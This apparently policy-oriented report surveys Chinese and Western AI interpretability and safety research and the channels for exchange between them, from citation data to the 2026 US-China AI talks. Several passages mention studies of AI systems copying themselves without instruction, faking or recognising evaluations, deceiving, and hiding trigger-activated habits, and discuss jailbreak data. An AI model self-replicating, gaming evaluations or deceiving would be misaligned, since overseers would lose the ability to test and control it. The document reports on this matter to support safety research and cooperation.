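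Access to model weights is less of an obstacle than it was. As The Cognitive Revolution points out, some Chinese companies now release models with around a trillion parameters, and university groups in China or the West could download them. But running these models and recording their activations takes far more computing power than most departments have. Model size therefore creates a bigger gap between company labs and universities than between China and the West.

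The table gives examples of similar work on both sides.

| Kind of work | In China | In the West |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining outputs through inputs | Zhang Quanshi, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | SHAP, University of Washington |
| Theory of training | Xu Zhi-Qin, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Timaeus; University of Melbourne |
| Networks interpretable by design | Ma Yi, University of Hong Kong | OpenAI's transformers with mostly zero weights |
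| Features and circuits | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Anthropic; Google DeepMind |
| How models store facts and beliefs | Zhejiang University | Northeastern University; Tel Aviv University |

### What citation data show

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts English-language articles on AI safety, which it defines very broadly to include fairness and security. By its count, the United States produced the most articles from 2019 to 2024, and China the second most.

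| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth in yearly output | 66% | 365% |
| Share of all articles | 21% | 12% |
| Share of highly cited articles | 30% | 16% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |

China's average is lower partly because its output grew much faster, so more of its articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. ETO's list of highly cited articles adjusts for this by taking the top 10 per cent from each year. About 13.5 per cent of Chinese articles are on the list, compared with 13.9 per cent of American ones.

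A citation gap remains among the most successful articles. Tsinghua has 145 on the list, more than any other organisation, but they average 163 citations each, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's 126. American researchers seem to write more of the papers that a whole field cites.

ETO's earlier figures are a poor guide to the trend. *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share at 40 per cent for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30 per cent for 2018 to 2023. Both put China's share at 12 per cent. The second report implies about 13,500 American articles, but the figure for 2019 to 2024 is only 11,829, even though that period replaces 2018 with a later year, when output was higher. ETO's data or methods have probably changed, for instance in how many articles have a known country, so the apparent halving of the American share in two years is not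 reliable.

These totals also provide little information about interpretability. ETO's *Map of Science*, last updated on 15 October 2026, is more suitable because it sorts papers into over 91,000 clusters by their citations and text. ETO's older *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* analysed 18 clusters that emphasise subjects such as explainability, robustness and privacy, and found that the United States and China led. China is a major producer of research in that broad area.

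The evidence for mechanistic interpretability is much weaker. Someone who filtered ETO's map reported in an online comment that Chinese institutions had over 10 per cent of the papers in an explainability cluster but less than 10 per cent in the mechanistic interpretability cluster. This would need to be checked against the current map before it could be treated as a finding, because ETO revises its clusters as new papers appear. The 10 per cent cutoff also doesn't show how large either share was. Counting papers misses the blog posts in which Western researchers published much of their early work, so it could understate the Western lead.

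### Do the two sides read each other?

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used nearly two million AI papers to compare how often countries co-author and cite each other's work with what they would expect if each country chose its partners at random. The United States and China wrote more papers together and cited each other more over time, but both grew more slowly than the countries' output would predict. The shortfall widened between 2000 and 2021.

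Their measure adds up citations in both directions, so it can't show which side cites the other less. It also covers all of AI, and its data end before ChatGPT's release. Safety researchers may cite differently, since the field was small in China until 2023 and most of its founding papers were in English.

More recent evidence suggests that Chinese readers follow Western safety writing closely. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analysed 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. About 85 per cent took no position on the essay they discussed. Coverage of "AI 2027", a scenario about a race to superintelligence, probably had more than a million readers, as did coverage of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although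 it was a central theme of all four essays.

These readers follow technology news, and few study neural networks. The four essays also discuss the future of AI, not circuits or features, so their popularity doesn't show that Chinese researchers have adopted Western research aims. One Chinese professor with many safety publications told the host of The Cognitive Revolution that colleagues didn't read "AI 2027" because it was "too political". The professor was surprised to hear that Americans swap estimates of the probability of catastrophe over lunch.

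Research papers are better evidence. The host matched several recent Chinese papers with Western ones:

- Fudan's work on self-replication with that of Palisade Research, an American non-profit
- Fudan's work on evaluation faking with studies by Anthropic
- DeceptionBench with Apollo Research's work on deception
- a Chinese talk on removing dangerous abilities from a model made up of many sub-networks with a project by Anthropic and AE Studio

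He picked these papers because they resembled Western work, so they can't show how typical the resemblance is. The resemblance also doesn't prove that one side copied the other. Researchers in several countries began studying evaluation awareness at about the same time, when models became good enough to notice when they were being tested.

Borrowing from Western research is easier to trace in interpretability. OpenMOSS extended Anthropic's circuit graphs to cover attention, and its Llama Scope followed a similar release by Google DeepMind within months. The Zhejiang agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These groups use and extend Western tools to study the same problems, so at least part of the Chinese field now works within the Western research programme.

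Western researchers seem to follow Chinese work less closely than Chinese researchers follow Western work. The host says a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reports daily on American safety debates, but found no English coverage of Tsinghua's new safety hub. Western researchers do use some Chinese results. Barez and colleagues appear to cite Peking University's Safe RLHF alongside Anthropic's work as a standard example of safety training. Some imbalance is likely to last, because Chinese researchers need English to publish at the main conferences and few Western researchers read Chinese.

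Western research has also moved closer to Chinese practice. Nanda's team now judges a method by whether it works on a task, much as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* recommends. OpenAI has trained transformers with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to read, which is similar in spirit to the white-box transformer. The methods are converging faster than the aims, since Nanda's tasks concern safety and many Chinese tasks concern performance.

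### Why the differences exist

Timing explains a good deal of the difference in methods. Western mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models in 2021, while most Chinese groups had no capable open-weight model to study until 2023. The gap has largely closed for sparse autoencoders and circuits as Chinese groups have gained experience, which is what we would expect if timing were the main cause. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because some Chinese researchers started early and still didn't take up the Western concern with hidden goals. Peking University and Microsoft researchers, for example, were already looking for knowledge neurons in 2021.

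Access to frontier models explains why Anthropic could study evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no university could, but it doesn't explain differences between universities, which mostly work on the same open models. Chinese companies have had full access to their own large models for years, yet none has become known for interpretability the way Anthropic has. Access to a model's weights evidently doesn't lead a company to do prominent interpretability research unless it also has a strong reason to examine them.

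Funding probably affects the choice of questions more than the choice of methods. Western academics developed many methods for studying model internals before much charitable money arrived. Donors mainly supported people who wanted to prepare for dangers that current models might not yet pose. China has few such donors, so a professor there who spends a year looking for hidden goals and finds none may have little to put in a grant report.

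Many Western researchers took up interpretability because they already believed that AI might deceive people, whereas Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, came to it as an engineer. He regards poor explainability, like fragility, as a defect of current AI that a better generation of systems should correct. On that view, the natural solution is to build a better model.

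Chinese researchers have also considered the more alarming risks. Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2021 he and six colleagues listed uninterpretable models among the sources of danger from general AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that many younger Chinese researchers use X to follow the international debate. But China had no equivalent of MATS or LessWrong to turn this concern into a research community.

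The effects of funding and background are hard to separate, because in the West the same donors paid for the research and for the forums and training programmes that drew people into it. Tsinghua's safety hub may help to distinguish these effects from the effect of access to models. Its students will have the usual open-weight models, but they will also have visiting researchers from abroad and money that apparently comes from donors. If they start looking for goals that nobody deliberately trained into a model, that would suggest that lack of access to frontier models was not the main obstacle to such work.

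## Which technical subjects suit exchange between Chinese and Western researchers?

Chinese and Western researchers already study many of the same open-weight models with similar tools, so they could check each other's work. But some subjects are much safer to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of how subjects differ in this respect.

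Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

### The risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperation. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives their ratings for four areas of research.

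| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Reveals secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

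Verification means checking an existing claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides know. Infrastructure is riskier than either because a shared computing cluster can serve other purposes. Evaluations often use techniques that bring out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use these techniques to improve its own models. For example, "think step by step" began as a prompt that raised test scores, and some reasoning models now have it in their built-in instructions.

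These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and everyone who wrote the paper gave a Western affiliation. Chinese researchers might worry about different leaks. The paper also doesn't rate interpretability, but its reasoning suggests four criteria that apply to any subject:

- **Both sides gain.** Rivals cooperate when each expects a benefit, as with the nuclear devices.
- **Little capability leaks.** The work shouldn't make models much more powerful, either everywhere or for one side.
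- **Either side can check the results.** Partners then don't have to trust each other's reports.
- **Nobody needs access to a secret model.** This limits both the exposure of secrets and the opportunities for tampering.

### What researchers agreed in Singapore

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Its first example is risk thresholds, which define how dangerous a model's abilities must be before someone has to act.

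A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua were on its steering committee. The new edition adds several areas of mutual interest, including the safety of open-weight models, incident reporting, and filters that remove dangerous material from training data.

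Filters that remove dangerous text from training data are a strong candidate for exchange because they are easy to share and no developer benefits from training a model on instructions for biological weapons. In one experiment described in the 2026 edition, a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering would help with the problem that Yang Yaodong's group found, in which a little further training undoes a model's safety training. A detailed filter could show an attacker which texts to look for, so developers should share the working filter without publishing the examples used to build it.

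The two documents are good evidence that researchers on both sides find these subjects acceptable to discuss, but weaker evidence of what anyone will share. The 2026 contributors didn't all agree on how to rank the priorities.

Other experts have proposed similar subjects. Xue Lan suggested safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols in remarks published by Tsinghua University. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges on loss-of-control risks, models that recognise when they are being tested, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can do. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also quotes James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control, which he rejected as a framework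 for now, partly because the two countries see the risks differently.

### Replicating results and testing explanations

Replicating interpretability results on open-weight models meets all four criteria well. For instance, a Western group could check the Zhejiang agents' finding that one attention head in Pythia-1B is crucial for answering questions about another person's beliefs. The model is public, small and harmless, and the prediction is precise. Both sides would gain, because many results in the field come from a single team whose choices may have affected the outcome.

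The main objection to exchange on interpretability is that the research can make models more capable. This concern is serious for theories of training, since the Shanghai work on starting weights led directly to better models. Alignment research can have the same effect. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example, citing Peking University's Safe RLHF paper. An explanation of a finished model with a billion parameters reveals much less about how to improve models. Once a method is public, cooperation adds only the unpublished know-how of the people who use it. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid joint work on unpublished training methods, but a weak reason to avoid replicating published findings.

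The exchange may also not be worth the effort. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says it is unclear how much practical value mechanistic interpretability adds to simpler methods. Shared tests of whether explanations are faithful would help answer this, since researchers could check every method against the same known answers.

One such test could use pairs of small networks that give identical outputs but compute them differently, like the two three-word networks described earlier. Researchers would score each method on whether it could tell the networks in each pair apart.

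A harder test would be for one team to plant a harmless habit in an open-weight model, such as answering in rhyme whenever a prompt mentions a lighthouse. The other team would have to find the habit without knowing the trigger, which SafeSeek can't do. The first team could publish a cryptographic hash of the answer beforehand, which wouldn't reveal the answer but would let anyone check later that the team hadn't changed it.

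### An illustration: how a model handles "not good"

The following joint study is hypothetical. It asks whether Harsanyi interactions and sparse autoencoder features identify the same joint effect of two words.

The model is Llama-3.1-8B, because the Llama Scope autoencoders for it are already public. The task is to classify 400 ten-word film reviews, such as "I saw it yesterday and the plot was not good". The output v is the log odds that the model's next word is "negative" rather than "positive". The joint effect of "not" and "good" is

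J = v(all words) − v(without "not") − v(without "good") + v(without both).

If AND interactions alone describe the output, J is the sum of all 256 interactions that include both words. J depends on only four outputs, so it stays the same however researchers divide the output between AND and OR interactions. That division can make the full lists of interactions unstable. J also depends on the baseline that stands for a missing word, so the teams would agree on one baseline in advance and repeat the study with another.

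The study has four steps:

1. Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University calculates J for every review, and the full list of interactions for 200 of them, using only the model's outputs.
2. A Western group uses the other 200 reviews to find up to 20 features that respond to negated praise, without seeing the Shanghai results.
3. The Western group switches those features off in the first 200 reviews. It subtracts their contribution from the activations and leaves everything else unchanged, which avoids the errors that come from replacing the activations with a full reconstruction.
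4. Both groups recalculate J and the interactions, then run each other's code.

The table shows what a successful result might look like for one review, with invented numbers.

| | All words | Without "not" | Without "good" | Without both | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Features switched off | −1.5 | −2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Here J falls by 78 per cent. The model still treats "good" as praise when "not" is missing, but it has mostly lost the ability to combine the two words.

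The Shanghai group supplies the code for calculating interactions, and the Western group the code for switching features off. Fudan's OpenMOSS team has already supplied one set of autoencoders. The Western group trains a second set, because autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn noticeably different features. Calculating the full lists of interactions before and after features are switched off takes about 410,000 short runs of the model, which a university department has the computing power to do.

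The two methods would agree if the study met all of these conditions, which the groups would set before starting:

- The groups get almost identical values of J from the same files.
- Switching off the chosen features at least halves J in 160 of the 200 reviews.
- Switching off the same number of equally active features, chosen at random, lowers J by less than a tenth on average.
- Interactions that don't include both words change by less than a fifth on average.
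- The results hold for both sets of autoencoders and both baselines.

These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them early stops either group from later choosing ones that suit its results. If J barely changed, the autoencoders might have missed the relevant features, or the model might combine the words in another layer. If random features lowered J just as much, the intervention would probably have damaged the model in general.

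Zhang's group would learn whether the interactions it identifies correspond to anything inside the model, and the Western group would get an independent test of its features. The exchange would reveal little sensitive information, since film reviews are harmless and the model is already public.

### Certified robustness

Rival researchers can easily check some robustness guarantees for image classifiers. For example, anyone with the weights of a Peking University distance network can certify an image in a single run. The Peking design and the American *LipNeXt* use different limits on how an image may be changed, so a useful first project would be to train both on the same photographs and certify them under both limits.

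Bucknall and colleagues count formal verification, which proves that a system meets a specification, among the less risky subjects for exchange. They call current methods "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents, so the benefit for language models would be small for now. Exchange could also leak some capability, because a classifier that is hard to fool would be useful in a military drone. Partners could reduce this risk by using only public datasets of everyday objects.

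### Evaluation methods and mutual recognition

In March 2026 China's standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen. At its first meeting, on 31 March, he called for exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country would accept a safety test carried out in another.

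Companies that sell in both markets would save the cost of duplicate tests. Some already take part in WG9, whose 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). An opinion article in the state-run Beijing Review (2026) also urged China and the United States to discuss mutual recognition of standards.

Mutual recognition is much harder than an exchange of methods. Shenzhen Government Online (2026) quotes a speaker at an Asia-Pacific standards meeting as saying that the idea looks very good but meets many barriers in practice. For AI, one barrier is that Chinese tests cover political content. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that a TC260 standard includes tests for political control over a model's output, and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)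 assesses "public order and morality". A Western regulator could accept a Chinese result on cyberattacks without accepting these categories, but only if testers report each category separately.

Missing information is another barrier. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and it has usually published results without naming the models. A foreign regulator can't recognise a result without knowing which model was tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that reports also give the model's version, the tools and environment available to it, the methods used to elicit its capabilities, and the definition of success.

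A Chinese and a Western laboratory could start by testing the same open-weight model with the same prompts. If they got different scores, they would need to find out why before any regulator relied on the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a natural partner. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the laboratory's risk evaluations were converging with American and British ones, although Chinese developers hadn't yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities.

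Research on models that recognise when they are being tested is even more suitable, because the problem undermines everyone's evaluations. Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo's evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers in either country could use open-weight models to determine why models became more cautious in Fudan's study of evaluation faking, and publish the whole experiment.

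Governments have also shown interest in exchanging methods. In November 2026, before a planned meeting with Chinese leaders, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### Ways to verify agreements

If countries agreed to limit how they train or use AI, each would want to check that the others complied. One way is to build chips with mechanisms that report who is running what, where and on how much hardware, without revealing the model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes these mechanisms among its areas of mutual interest.

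Joint development has a special advantage for verification tools, because neither side is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone. But a partner could hide a flaw in the tool and exploit that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest open-source development, with rewards for people who find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. AI verification tools could similarly reveal only what both sides had agreed to disclose.

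Work on chips may still expose sensitive designs, so academics would do better to start with software. One group could claim to have trained a small model on a particular dataset, and the other could try to confirm or disprove the claim. The two groups would then swap roles and try to cheat the test. This exercise needs no secret models and would give both sides a realistic idea of how easy the test is to fool.

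Verification tools are far from ready for use in a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats verifying claims about AI systems as an open technical problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting the research early, testing verification between two countries, and then extending it to others. Researchers who reject that proposal's aim could still use the tools to check more modest commitments.

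### What researchers shouldn't share

Data from red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can help real attackers. In a 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems. A company can fix a model that runs on its own servers, so researchers can often share an attack safely after the fix. But nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model, so waiting to share an attack on one offers little protection.

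This rules out sharing collections of working jailbreaks for open-weight models, the dangerous answers these produce, or instructions for disabling the circuits that make such models refuse. Researchers could still exchange success rates, broad types of attack and code for defences. To compare attacks directly, they could train a model to refuse harmless questions, such as ones about gardening, and test the attacks on it.

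Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are also a poor choice for exchange, even though they cover some of the most serious risks. The questions can contain specialist knowledge, and someone who wants to build a dangerous model could use the scores as a guide. Partners could discuss the thresholds for action, the statistics and the format of reports without exchanging the questions. Bucknall and colleagues consider it less risky to cooperate on testing the systems that monitor models than on testing the models themselves.

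Even harmless tests lose their value if developers train on the answers. Partners should therefore publish the method and some sample questions but keep the rest private until after the test. A stronger safeguard is double-blind evaluation, in which the testers can't read the model's parameters and the developer can't see the tests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that such secure testing is possible but still needs much engineering work. Until it is available, the two sides can realistically accept each other's results only for open-weight models, because either side can repeat the test on the same weights.

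## Through which channels can exchange happen, and what blocks it?

Most exchange between Chinese and Western researchers happens without anyone arranging it. A group publishes a paper, its code and sometimes a model's weights, and people abroad start using them. Expert meetings and talks between governments involve far fewer people, but they can settle questions that publishing can't, such as whom to contact when a model gets out of control.

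### Papers, open models and workshops

Open publication has produced the clearest results so far. OpenMOSS, for example, built Llama Scope on an American model, and Western academics can study the internals of Alibaba's Qwen in the same way. This channel keeps working when governments quarrel because neither side needs the other's permission. But papers rarely describe failed experiments or the small practical choices that make a method work.

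Researchers pass on more of that knowledge through joint papers and visits. Several of the Chinese projects, including SafeSeek and the Zhejiang system of research agents, had partners in Singapore. Singapore has also become a convenient place to meet because Chinese and American citizens can both visit briefly without a visa. In April 2025 it hosted the ICLR conference and the meeting that led to the first Singapore Consensus.

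FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, holds alignment workshops alongside such conferences and puts the talks online, including Deng's introduction to Zhang Quanshi's interaction theory. Foreign researchers can learn the basics of the theory quickly from a talk like this, though it's hard to tell how many go on to use it.

### Meetings of experts

In Track 2 dialogues, people who don't hold public office discuss government policy. The best known on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first one near Oxford. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement.

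| Meeting | Main points of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good; countries should prepare jointly for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should provide safety assurances before deployment; red lines should be verifiable |

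The series continued in London in April 2026. Its statements are not binding, but the Beijing red lines influenced research. Shanghai AI Laboratory adopted them in its 45-degree paper, and the Fudan team put "red line" in the title of its first self-replication study. Both groups used the idea to decide what to measure, which is better evidence of influence than signatures on a statement.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It deals mainly with military AI, and its products include a joint glossary. The glossary matters because the two sides can't agree on limits if they understand words like 安全 differently.

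In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts in the dialogue had been discussing limits on military AI for years. Their discussions may have made the agreement easier to reach, but both governments had their own reasons to want it, so no one can say how much the dialogue contributed.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

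Since February 2025, foreign AI safety institutes have had a Chinese counterpart to talk to, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" before "safety" and uses "research network", a more accurate description than "association".

Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found a coalition of existing bodies, much like the institutes in Canada, France and India, where the British and American institutes began as new government organisations. Its members include:

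- universities, above all Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number it uses
- state-backed laboratories, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI
- research bodies under the industry ministry, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They had international contacts and access to officials long before the association existed. According to Singer and colleagues, it mainly gives these figures a formal platform, and most of its influence will probably come through them and their own institutions.

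As of June 2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It didn't test models, although several of its members did, and it couldn't impose requirements on Chinese developers. Its leaders said they had the government's support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. A foreign institute could reach an understanding with CnAISDA and still not know whether any Chinese company would follow it.

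One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, may cause problems for foreign partners. It is also under the industry ministry and had little previous involvement in AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development. Either way, an American university would want to know whether a joint project involved the whole network or just one laboratory.

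### The official talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current talks grew out of trade diplomacy. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit led to a Board of Trade. The Beijing and Washington meetings also produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

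China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Because the Geneva meeting came earlier, this was the first only under the trade mechanism. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

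After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese statement used "AI".

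The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War hotline, but neither government has explained how it will work. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

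玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a possible agenda in early October. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the November China–US AI Talks Discuss?"), cited a Chinese source close to the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would move on to specific issues in November. It proposed three:

- a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
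- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines, required information and consequences for failing to report
- a wider setting for AI governance, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries

The first two need technical advice. In one of Fudan's experiments, a model copied itself because the researchers told it to, and in another, a system copied itself without being told to. A rule requiring a report whenever a model copied itself would cover both, although only the second suggests a loss of control. People who have run such tests are well placed to write a better rule.

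### Did the November exchange take place?

It isn't clear that it did. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026). The reporter may have asked the wrong ministry, since the commerce ministry had announced the September talks.

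On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke about sharing testing methods and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention a round of the AI dialogue.

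The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major" military operations, and the second would be a much narrower promise. The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, so the scope of the agreement is uncertain.

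On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. The photo ran with Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026), which proposed that China and the US discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders clearly talked about AI in Shenzhen, but that was not a working session in which specialists compare tests.

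There is also no public sign that researchers took part in either the September or the November talks. Their influence seems to have been indirect. 玉渊谭天 spoke to a core participant in the Track 2 talks, a former OpenAI engineer, and California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could build trust with China first if Washington moved slowly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

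China also doesn't want the bilateral talks to replace wider ones. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun supported the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel. Keeping AI in the trade talks gives it the attention of powerful officials, but a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks too.

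### Sanctions lists and conferences

People often confuse the American restriction lists, which forbid different things. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American goods and technology to the organisations on it. It doesn't forbid Americans to talk to them, and export rules generally don't apply to published research. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals is much stricter, and Americans need permission to do any business with those on it.

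The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of AI to the Entity List in March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch. An American laboratory can still read the academy's papers and download its models, but it would probably need a licence to send the academy unpublished technical data or advanced chips. Many universities would rather avoid a listed partner than pay lawyers to work out which activities are legal.

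In 2019 the engineering society IEEE applied a US list of restricted companies too broadly and stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It let them return within days, after Chinese scientists protested and the US government clarified the rules.

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when NeurIPS published submission rules that would have excluded institutions on a wide range of American lists, including some that restrict only exports. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a large state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers from that year's conference when judging researchers' work. NeurIPS apologised and limited the rule to the stricter Treasury list.

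Chinese researchers therefore kept their access, but the dispute showed how quickly they could lose it. The federation that called for the boycott also publishes the ranking that puts NeurIPS in class A. If it removed the conference from the list, Chinese researchers would have less reason to submit there, even if American law allowed them to.

### Visas and research rules

Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. This affects people from several strong engineering universities, whatever they work on. In May 2025 the US government said it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, although Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. This uncertainty makes it risky to plan a doctorate or a long visit.

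NeurIPS opened a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly for researchers who had trouble getting American visas. Researchers there can present their work, but they miss the informal conversations at the main site. Chinese academics may also face limits at home, since public universities usually have to approve official trips abroad.

American researchers with federal grants must disclose foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars them from foreign talent programmes that the government considers harmful. These rules don't ban joint papers, but the Justice Department's China Initiative made many scientists of Chinese descent wary of working with China. It ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted academics in several cases that later collapsed. The two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

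China also restricts technology exports. Since 2020, its list of controlled technologies has included some kinds of speech recognition and personalised recommendation, which companies can't transfer abroad without a licence. The rules cover transfers through technical cooperation too, so a joint project could need approval even if nobody sells anything. Interpretability research on a public model is unlikely to be restricted, but a university's lawyers may be reluctant to judge what the rules cover.

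### Chips, closed models and language

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best China could buy with a licence. Small interpretability studies don't need such chips, but the restrictions make it harder for Chinese universities to study the largest open-weight models.

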